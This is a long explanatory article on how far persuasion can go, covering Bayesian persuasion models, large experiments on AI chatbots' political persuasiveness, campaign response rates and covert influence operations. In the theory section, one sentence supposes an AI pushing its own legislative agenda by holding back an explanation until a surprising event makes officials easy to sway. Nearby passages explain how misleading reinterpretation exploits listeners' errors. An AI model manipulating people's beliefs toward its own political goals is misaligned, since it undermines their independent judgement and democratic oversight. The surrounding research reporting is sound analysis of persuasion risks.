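$\Pr(h \mid \text{state})$ can't exceed one, and the listener won't switch unless $\Pr(h)$ is at least $D$, so the posterior is at most the prior divided by $D$. To change a belief by a large amount, a persuader has to claim that the facts are strong evidence for an unlikely state. But the facts themselves are then unlikely under the persuader's interpretation, which makes it hard to believe.

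Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a broker selling an investment fund to a client called Pat. Pat thinks 20% of such funds are good, and he will invest if his belief that this one is good reaches 50%. He also thinks that good funds have high returns in 75% of years and bad funds in 25%, so he expects a high return 35% of the time. This fund had a high return last year, which on his own interpretation makes it 43% likely to be good. Pat would reject a claim that only good funds ever have high returns, because it would make a high return only 20% likely, compared with 35% on his own interpretation. The broker's best option is to say that good funds always have high returns and bad ones do in just under 19% of years. That also makes a high return 35% likely, so Pat accepts it, his belief rises to 20/35, or 57%, and he invests.

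The average posterior no longer has to equal the prior, because the broker chooses her interpretation after seeing the facts. If the fund had a low return, which Pat thought was 65% likely, his own interpretation would lower his belief to 8%. The broker could raise it to 20/65, or 31%, by arguing that good funds tend to start with a bad year. Averaged over both outcomes, Pat's belief would be 40%, twice his prior.

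Surprising facts leave people more open to persuasion because they make $D$ small. Suppose Pat had given very high returns only a 7% chance. Then 20/7 is more than one, so the bound disappears and the broker can make him certain that the fund is good. The same could happen in politics. Suppose a minister gives a 5% chance to the claim that a whole class of reactors is unsafe. After a minor fault that she had given a 50% chance, a persuader can raise her belief to 10% at most, but after an accident that she had given a 4% chance, he can make her certain. An AI trying to get a new law passed might do best to prepare its explanation and wait for a suitably surprising event.

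Knowing the correct interpretation doesn't fully protect the listener, because chance events often look like a pattern afterwards. Schwartzstein and Sunderam describe an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. Suppose her chance of success was the same each time. An investor who knows this, but doesn't know what the chance was, should put her next company's chance of success at 57%. A persuader says that she changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. Her record is about five times as likely under this false story as under the true one, and the story raises the forecast to 80%.

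A long record can make this worse. Any exact sequence of events is improbable, so every extra fact that is open to interpretation lowers $D$ and gives the persuader more room. Facts with only one accepted meaning give him less room, and enough of them will settle what the listener believes. The bound also depends on her keeping her own prior. Schwartzstein and Sunderam note that if the persuader could change her prior as well, he could produce any belief she was willing to entertain.

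Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume a listener who is naive in some respects. She can't think of new interpretations herself, she doesn't allow for the persuader having seen the data before choosing his interpretation, and she doesn't trust him less because he has an interest in what she believes. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that misleading persuasion is still possible when listeners apply a stricter test to biased speakers. It is also possible when listeners average the competing interpretations instead of choosing one, although a listener whose own interpretation fits the data badly is then harder to persuade, because she still gives it some weight.

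### What extra intelligence can change

Neither limit depends on the persuader's intelligence. The $p/t$ limit depends on the listener's prior and threshold, and the limit on reinterpretation depends on her prior and how well she can already explain the facts. A more intelligent persuader can get closer to these limits, because finding the best message takes work. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats computing resources, whether in a brain or a machine, as a main factor in how hard persuasion is. But once a persuader has found the best message for a listener who updates correctly, more intelligence doesn't help.

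Real listeners make mistakes, and a more intelligent persuader could find and exploit more of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow offer some indirect evidence that policymakers make such mistakes. In their model of lobbying, an interest group facing a rational politician should pay either for a study that reveals everything or for no study. Yet industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended audience may not be fully rational, though the lobbyists may also be unable to commit to honest reporting, or may want something different from what the model assumes.

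How much an author's intelligence helps therefore depends on which mistakes the listener makes, and institutions can prevent some of those mistakes. If the regulator's staff traced all 49 reports to the same study and counted it once, the most any author could achieve would fall from about 90% approval to under 6%.

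## How persuasive is AI in experiments, and do the results show a ceiling?

The limits in the mathematical models depend on what a listener believes and which mistakes she makes, and nobody can observe either directly in a real person. Experiments measure how far people's views shift. Since 2024, well over 100,000 people have taken part in them. Many of the largest experiments come from a group led by Kobi Hackenburg at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Most report their results in points on a 0–100 scale.

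### Model size and single messages

In 2024 many people expected AI to become more persuasive as models grew, because many other abilities had improved with size. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 language models. The smallest had 70 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the largest probably had at least 300 billion. Each model wrote messages of 150 to 250 words on ten American policy issues. The researchers randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read one of these messages, a message by a human researcher or nothing, and then asked for their opinion.

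A model of average size shifted opinion by 5.8 points, and each doubling in size added about 0.9 points. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models of the time, did not significantly outperform a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly outperformed the human writers. The larger models seem to have been more persuasive mainly because they wrote coherently, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. The best models already had perfect scores on these three measures, so making them larger couldn't improve those scores.

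*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), an earlier version of the study, described an "imminent ceiling", estimated at about 12 points, for single messages from models without special training in persuasion. The final version is more cautious and says only that growth in model size may soon reach an "effective ceiling" in this one setting.

The data don't clearly show whether persuasiveness reaches a ceiling or keeps growing slowly. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted several curves to their results, including a logarithmic curve, which keeps rising ever more slowly, and a log-logistic curve, which levels off. The log-logistic curve fitted best, but only by a moderate margin. A model with 3 trillion parameters would be about 2.9 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion if the logarithmic curve is right, but less than one point more persuasive if the log-logistic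 curve is right.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

A chatbot can answer objections, which a single message can't. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Later that year, with a much larger sample, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) found that conversation was clearly more persuasive. In that study, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points with a 200-word message and by about 9 in conversation. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 10.5.

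The study also compared ways of making an AI more persuasive. Some involve post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text.

| Change to the AI | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the main training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different post-training | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 replies (openly available models) | 2.3 |
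| The same for AI companies' own models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

Picking from 12 replies is a simple version of the message search described earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model on past conversations to predict how far each reply would shift the listener. If the replies' effects follow a bell curve, picking from 1,000 replies would only about double the gain from picking from 12. The AI companies' own models gained less from this method, perhaps because their replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

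The small gain from personal information supports sceptics who doubt that people differ enough for tailored arguments to matter much. In some versions, the AI knew the listener's opinion and the reasons for it, along with details such as age, gender and party. This never added more than a point. However, a survey profile contains much less information than years of private messages, so the result doesn't show what an AI with access to such messages could do.

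Telling models to use facts made them more persuasive than telling them to use psychological techniques. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgement and invites people to talk about their experiences, both did worse than this basic instruction. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, although the most persuasive versions were also less accurate.

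From these results, the researchers estimated that an AI with the best combination of features would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. Both estimates are above the 12 points in the 2024 forecast, but that forecast was about single messages, which stayed well below 12 points in the new study. There may therefore be a ceiling for one channel that does not apply to another.

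### Voters, candidates and campaign adverts

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of chatbots during real election campaigns. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) gives the main figures. Two months before the 2024 American presidential election, more than 2,300 people talked to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, about four times the effect of adverts tested in the two previous elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Trump. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles in 2025, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

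The American effects may have been smaller because voters had already heard so much about both candidates. By September 2024, little about Trump was new to American voters. The chatbots became far less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts, which fits this explanation. About a third of the American effect remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*.

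Comparing chatbots with adverts from older experiments is unreliable because the participants and settings differ. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared the two directly in two experiments with 10,417 Americans. In one, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower tuition fees at state colleges. The chatbot moved people by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the video by 0.35. After five weeks, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The other experiment used campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and again the chatbot had no advantage.

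Less than a year later, three of the same researchers found the opposite. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. On the same immigration question, the chatbots raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points and an advert raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the chatbots won over 13.6% of people and an advert an estimated 5.9%. The minimum wage advert figure is weaker evidence because a technical fault replaced the advert with a blank page, so the researchers had to adapt a result from their earlier study.

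Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbots' new advantage to better models, which may be right, but two other things also changed. The typical chatbot in the 2025 experiments wrote under 300 words, while the new ones wrote over 600. The researchers had also used training materials for human canvassers to tell the older chatbots to listen, show compassion and build rapport. *The levers* found that AI does worse with such methods than with no advice. The researchers gave half of the newer chatbots no advice and told the other half to use facts. Because the length and the instructions changed along with the models, the two studies can't show how much of the gain came from better models.

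The 2026 study also weakens the case that using facts always makes AI more persuasive. Instructing models to use facts made no overall difference in its first experiment, and it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

### Getting people to act

A change of opinion matters less in politics if it doesn't lead to action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, and agreed to receive updates. Conversations with an AI, averaging seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another.

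The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, adding 16.2 percentage points. A combination of all the strategies added 23.7. Across the strategies, effects on opinion and effects on signing were not significantly correlated. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because there were only eight strategies and they differed little in their effects on signing. There was also no correlation across the fifteen combinations of models and instructions in the other experiment.

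Changes of opinion came mostly from people who did not support the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. An AI may therefore be able to produce political action by mobilising people who already agree with it, without changing many minds. But signing a petition takes only a minute, so the results may not carry over to more demanding actions.

### AI against expert persuaders

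*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with much stronger opponents than adverts or members of the public. Its four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. In three of them, the listeners rated a British policy proposal, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

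Every group of human persuaders except the random members of the public competed for prizes of up to £1,000, which gave them a reason to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten policy issues that everyone in the three experiments argued about.

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift in points |
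|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | Had beaten most of 1,154 entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, with an AI coach | 9.7 |
| AI | 6 models | An instruction to use facts | About 13 |

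AI led the elite debaters by 4.6 points overall and was ahead on all ten issues. The researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments, adjusting for luck. None matched the AI's average, and the best, a coached debater, reached 9.9 points. Among listeners who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the human groups.

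**Coaching.** The researchers built a tool that let the debaters practise against the AI and read its instructions. It also showed them how far each of their own conversations had shifted the listener, and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards, they wrote slightly longer messages and made about 54% more factual claims. Their effect rose by one point, which could be chance. Compared with the AI in the same experiment, they had been 6.0 points behind before coaching and were 4.1 behind after it. (The 4.6-point lead is smaller than 6.0 because it uses the AI's results from all three experiments.)

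**Speed and length.** The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To test how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AIs write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted one and tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of zero and a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

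The tie suggests that the AI was no better than a champion debater at choosing what to put in a short message. It won because it could say much more. The experiment restricted speed and length together, so it can't show which mattered more. The rules also slowed the humans, who couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers might close part of the gap, although choosing the right answer would still take time.

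**Donations.** In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children. The firm had raised over £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so facts can evidently help get people to act when they are about the action itself. However, the canvassers were working in an unfamiliar medium, and the listeners were giving away money they had just received, which is easy to do.

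### How long the effects last

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the listeners again, and 2,782 people from the three experiments on opinions gave their views, a median of 10 months after the conversation. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

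Most of the fading probably happens early. In *The levers*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect had kept fading at that rate, almost none would have been left after ten months, but 14% of the AI's effect remained. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different models and participants, but it suggests that a conversation has a large effect that fades within weeks and a small one that lasts much longer.

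The difference matters for the listener ceiling, the limit on what repeated contact can achieve. If each monthly conversation adds 13 points and 60% of the total fades before the next, the shift levels off at about 22 points. If a small part of each shift is permanent, the total could keep growing past that level. Growth could also stop well before 22 points, because the tenth conversation on the same subject may add little. None of these experiments tested a long series of conversations on one issue.

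### Diminishing returns or a maximum?

With diminishing returns, each further gain takes more effort than the last, but gains can continue indefinitely, whereas a ceiling stops them. The expert study provides good evidence of diminishing returns. Across 13 groups of humans and AIs, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of factual claims in a conversation, a relationship that accounted for 89% of the variation between the groups.

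The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the unrestricted AI made about 37, and the unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, each further gain of 4.2 points requires multiplying the number of claims by about 3.1. The next 4.2 points would therefore take about 114 claims, and the 4.2 after that about 350. These figures are extrapolations, since nobody has tested a conversation with 114 claims, and the relationship might break down long before that point.

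A logarithm has no maximum, but reading speed limits how many claims a person can take in during a conversation. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, with roughly one claim every 50 words. At 240 words a minute, a typical adult reading speed, someone who spent all 14 minutes of a typical conversation reading could get through about 3,400 words. At the same density of claims, that would be about 65 claims and roughly 2 more points of persuasion. At the restricted AI's density of about one claim every 30 words, it would be about 115 claims and roughly 4 more points. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, even an extremely capable AI could add only a few points to a conversation of this length.

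The number of claims may not be what matters, though. The coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation and tied with an AI that made 12, so they must have got more out of each claim or persuaded people in some other way. An AI that combined their skill with its own speed might do better than the extrapolation suggests. The study compares different kinds of persuader, and the pattern among them may not hold for a new one.

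Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims might persuade better, and each would imply a different limit. First, every claim may add a little, in which case persuasion should stop growing when the AI runs out of relevant claims or the listener stops taking them in. Second, most claims may do nothing, but a long list is more likely to include the one the listener cares about. An AI that could identify that claim in advance would then need only that one. Third, people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, in which case extra claims would add little once the case looked strong.

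If persuasion had a ceiling, increasingly skilled persuaders would all achieve the same effect. There are some hints of this. Among the AI companies' own models in *The levers*, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. The best combination of features in that study had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and the AIs in the expert study, some of them much newer, averaged about 13. But the two studies used different issues and control groups, and the models in the expert study were not specially trained to persuade. The expert study also ended in May 2026, so it doesn't cover later models.

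The scale can produce a false ceiling. Someone who starts at 90 on a 100-point scale can't move up by more than 10 points, however good the argument is. In the expert study, the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among listeners who were fairly hostile to the proposal and 3.7 among those who were fairly favourable, and the researchers think this limit may explain part of the difference. Averages also don't show how individuals responded. About half of the initial opponents still didn't support the proposal after talking to an AI, but a single short conversation can't show whether anything else would have persuaded them.

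Some theories in psychology predict a hard limit on persuasion. *The levers*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, mentions this possibility and cites Mercier, whose account of open vigilance implies that people are difficult to mislead. The paper's experiments were not designed to find such a limit. The results so far show that gains in persuasion are getting harder to achieve, but not whether they will stop.

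### Speech, video and relationships

The AIs in these experiments communicated only in writing, and they can produce 300 words in a second. Speech would remove much of that advantage, because listeners can't follow speech much faster than people normally talk. It would also help the human debaters, who typed about 34 words a minute, because people commonly speak at about 150. If AI's lead comes mostly from producing more words in the same time, the lead should be smaller in a spoken debate, unless AI voices are unusually persuasive.

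Video might add trust and sympathy, and human persuaders may benefit from those more than AI does. Earlier experiments suggest the gain would be modest. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one in which political videos were only slightly more persuasive than text, and another in which skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither experiment tested an AI that could watch a listener's face and adjust what it said.

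The largest gap in the evidence is how long relationships affect persuasion. The persuaders and listeners in the experiments were strangers, and a doctor or an old friend might have been more persuasive than any debater. An AI could also become a familiar adviser. Someone who has relied on an assistant for a year may defer to it on a new law without asking for any supporting claims.

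## Do the effects found in experiments appear in real campaigns?

Everyone who talked to an AI in these experiments had agreed to do so, usually for money. A campaign has to get the attention of people who are busy, suspicious or tired of politics. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as a two-step process in which people have to receive a message before they can accept or reject it. Experiments ensure that people receive the message, so their results show only how people respond once they have received it.

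Reach, $r$, is the share of the intended audience that receives a message and pays attention to it. If a message shifts those people by $e$ points on average and has no effect on anyone else, the average shift across the whole audience is $r \times e$. A chatbot twice as persuasive as an advert therefore has a smaller overall effect than the advert if it reaches fewer than half as many people. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks getting someone's attention is the hard part.

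### Campaigns before AI

Before campaigns used AI, political scientists had found that campaigning did little to persuade voters. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted randomly chosen voters, for example by doorstep visit, phone or post. Their best estimate of the effect on people's choice of candidate in American general elections was zero. Contact long before the election did change some minds, but the effect faded.

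Adverts had small effects even on people who definitely saw them. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck published experiments that tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential race on about 34,000 people. An advert changed a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect was similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents. Voters already knew the candidates, which may explain the small effects both here and in the chatbot experiments before the 2024 election. Views on an unfamiliar policy are probably easier to change, and most of the large effects in AI experiments come from policy issues.

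Nobody knows exactly how much of an effect measured in an experiment remains in a real campaign. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect of a video in their experiment would remain if it were shown as an unskippable advert on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, but answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

### AI adverts in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks campaign advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-generated adverts in the 2024 election cycle, according to NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026). Spending grew quickly before the November 2026 midterms. The group's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) reports $19.7 million by late May, and its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports just under $80 million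 by early September. A later count, relayed by UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*, found nearly 300 adverts costing over $187 million. Republican candidates and their supporters accounted for more than 90% of the money.

All of these figures are probably too low, because the researchers find AI adverts through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, and most of the adverts they found carried no disclaimer. Even so, AI adverts seem to have been a small part of the campaign. The $19.7 million in late May was about 1% of the nearly $2 billion spent by then on adverts for congressional and governors' races.

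These adverts mainly used AI to make pictures. Some contained deepfakes, realistic videos of people doing things they never did. Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026) describes one in which Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist, runs around a state fair with a huge syringe. Other campaigns used AI to generate crowds or touch up ordinary footage. Every viewer of an advert sees the same fixed message and can't ask questions. The adverts' success or failure is therefore weak evidence of whether the conversations that did so well in experiments would work in real campaigns.

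### Chatbots in voters' text messages

Some campaigns did use AI for conversations, mostly by text message. A person usually writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, according to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). The campaign gives the chatbot speeches, press releases and other approved material to draw on. Marty Santalucia, a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, told CBS News (*Campaign texts, now powered by AI*) that his firm had trained an AI to "deep canvass", a method that had done poorly in Hackenburg's experiments.

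Very few voters replied. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a CBS report that only 1.7% of targeted voters in one campaign responded. A group supporting Chris Taylor for Wisconsin's Supreme Court told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million undecided voters and received over 10,000 responses. Chen and colleagues had the same problem earlier on Meta's social networks, even though they offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. They showed the offer to 8,253 users and got 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages.

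| Outreach | Audience | Replies or conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid offer on Meta (Chen and colleagues) | 8,253 people | 73 | 0.9% |
| Wisconsin court race (Wisconsin Public Radio) | 1.1 million people | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Vector Political's texts (CBS News) | 3 million texts | 35,000 | 1.2% of texts |
| One midterm campaign (Tadepalli) | Not given | Not given | 1.7% |

Santalucia gave KERA News a much higher response rate of 5–10%. That rate could be consistent with his firm's totals if each voter received several texts, or if many replies, perhaps just "stop", were too brief to count as a conversation. He also said that 10–20% of the people who respond go on to exchange ten or more texts. Tadepalli gives the same percentages for people who stay engaged for an hour or more, which is a different and more impressive claim.

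Campaigns and their suppliers disagree about how well this worked. Tadepalli says campaigns acknowledged that their AI adverts were not very effective. Santalucia is enthusiastic about the texts and says people engage with them, but he sells the service. Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work in Republican politics and at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns seemed to be "still very much in the experimental stage".

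A campaign could test whether its texts change minds by sending them to a random half of its target voters and later surveying both halves. None of the figures above comes from such a test, so they measure how many people replied but not how many changed their minds.

### Is AI persuasion missing?

Tadepalli accepts that AI outperforms expert humans in experiments, but argues that there is no sign of this in the real world. If superhuman persuasion were available to every campaign and intelligence agency, he thinks, its effects should be visible by now. He points to the low response rates, and notes that Republicans did most of the AI advertising and then lost badly. He adds that if AI messages had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

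His explanation is that experiments are persuasion in "easy mode". Participants volunteer their attention for a long conversation, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the AI by default. Simon made a similar argument in an earlier opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, adding that people avoid or discount information from sources they dislike.

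The election result is weak evidence for Tadepalli's conclusion, because too many other things affected it. Suppose AI adverts gained the Republicans half a point, but the polls underestimated the Democrats by four and a half points for other reasons. The Democrats would still have beaten their polls by four points. Polls taken in late October would also have included the effect of any advert that voters saw in September, so an advert could succeed without making a party beat its polls. And we can't tell from the result how the same candidates would have done with ordinary adverts.

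The response rates are much better evidence, but they only show that campaigns struggled to start conversations. AI could still have been very persuasive in the few conversations that took place. Tadepalli's subtitle, that AIs "can't make you listen", fits the evidence better than his claim that persuasion in experiments doesn't carry over to the real world.

### How much reach would it take?

Suppose everyone who replied to the campaign's texts had a conversation as effective as the ones in the study of expert persuaders, where AI shifted opinion by about 12.9 points. With a reach of 1.7%, the average shift across all targeted voters would be

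$$0.017 \times 12.9 \approx 0.2 \text{ points}.$$

A shift of 0.2 points would be undetectable given a polling error of four points. So even if AI was as persuasive in the midterms as in the laboratory, the results probably wouldn't show it.

To shift the average by 2 points, the campaign would need a reach of about 15.5% (2/12.9), nine times what it got. Better arguments couldn't make up the difference, because at a reach of 1.7%, each person who replied would have to shift by about 118 points on a 100-point scale. For this campaign, the limit on reach was tighter than any plausible limit on persuasion.

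These figures are generous to the AI in several ways:

- **Short exchanges.** If only the 10–20% of repliers who had long exchanges shifted by 12.9 points, and the rest didn't shift at all, the average would be between 0.02 and 0.04 points.
- **Fading.** If about 40% of the effect remains after a month, as in one earlier experiment, a 2-point shift that lasts that long needs a reach of about 39%. Ten months after the expert study, only 1.9 points remained, so a campaign that reached everybody would still fall slightly short.
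- **Who replies.** People who answer a political text may already support the candidate, or may want to tell the campaign to go away. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that paid survey participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than the people they recruited on Meta.

A campaign can still decide a close race when its average effect is tiny. Chen and colleagues assume that a conversation has a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, so 20 conversations produce one extra vote. If a campaign texted a million people and 1.7% responded, it would have 17,000 conversations and gain 850 votes. That's very little in most elections, but some candidates have lost by less.

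Chen and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote gained, including the cost of finding people to talk to it, compared with about $100 for a conventional video advert. This comparison assumes that all of the chatbot's experimental effect survives in the real world but only 1% of the advert's does, which was the lowest answer any of their experts gave. With the experts' median answer of 14%, the advert would cost about $7 per vote, making it cheaper than the chatbot.

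The chatbot is also harder to scale. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing their $1 offer to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes. They say this may be an upper bound, because the offer came from a university and people tend to respond better to universities than to other senders. The newer chatbots in their 2026 experiments were more persuasive, which should lower the cost of each vote, but they still can't persuade people who never start a conversation.

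### Resistance to the source

Many people object to campaigns using AI at all. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a campaign's planned outreach. They varied whether a human or an AI would do the talking and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people judged AI outreach to be less acceptable, less beneficial and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions than human outreach. They also trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid future contact with it. People reacted in a similar way to outreach that openly aimed to persuade, whether a human or an AI did the talking.

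AI did worse in both countries on five outcomes, but these did not include people's willingness to take part, which matters most for reach. The study also asked people to imagine an encounter, and they may behave differently when they receive a real text. In at least one case, people seemed less receptive in practice than the survey suggested. In 2024 Matthew Diemer, a congressional candidate in Ohio, tried an AI that made almost 1,000 calls to voters in five minutes. Nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing that the caller was an AI volunteer, he said in DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*.

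Once a conversation has started, knowing that the other party is an AI seems to matter much less. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, the chatbot told some participants that it was human and others that it was an AI, and it was equally persuasive with both groups.

Suspicion of political bias reduces persuasion. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to talk each of them out of it. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, illustrated with a photo of Sam Altman beside a politician from that party. Belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without the warning, and by 0.86 points with it, 28% less. The share of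 people who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without the warning and 22.1% with it.

The people who saw the warning wrote more and argued more, which suggests they were defending their side rather than ignoring the AI. They were also less willing to use AI to challenge their opinions again, so a reputation for bias could reduce how many people use a chatbot as well as how many accept what it says. If part of ChatGPT's persuasiveness comes from seeming neutral, a campaign's own chatbot lacks that advantage.

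Even the strongest warning reduced the effect by only 28%, which would cut a 12.9-point shift to 9.3 points. A response rate of 1.7% removes far more, over 98% of the potential effect, because most people never start the conversation.

### Foreign influence operations

Covert operations seem to have done no better, even though they avoid some of this resistance because they don't have to admit that they use AI or represent a party. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations that used ChatGPT, from countries including Russia, China and Iran. Its first report rated five operations on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. None scored above 2, according to Tadepalli. Many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

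AI made it cheaper for these operations to write posts, but the operations still had no audience. This fits what happened in the 2024 American election, when many people expected a flood of AI-generated misinformation. PolitiFact found that the flood never came. Falsehoods were already plentiful before AI, and PolitiFact found that the viral ones still relied mostly on old techniques, such as false claims in plain text and videos taken out of context.

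OpenAI can report only the operations it catches. An operation that attracted real followers and looked like an ordinary group of citizens would be harder to find, and one that used another company's model might never appear in OpenAI's reports. The first report also describes models that are now old. Low scores on the Breakout Scale are therefore good evidence that clumsy operations fail, but they don't rule out a few successful ones.

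Tadepalli adds a domestic example. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind, and he may well be right, but he offers no measurement, and people are not always aware of what influenced them. Many fake accounts might also make an opinion look more popular than it is, even if their arguments persuade nobody.

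### When voters come to the chatbot

In all of these cases, a persuader is looking for an audience. Reach could grow much faster if voters bring their questions to chatbots, as some already do. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in Los Angeles who asked Claude how to help keep a Republican mayoral candidate out of the final round. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than a Democratic city council member.

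Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,892 people in which 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) reports another survey, in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. About twice as many had already received election information through an AI summary in a search engine. Only 1% called AI their most credible source, although people may still be influenced by a source they don't consider the most credible.

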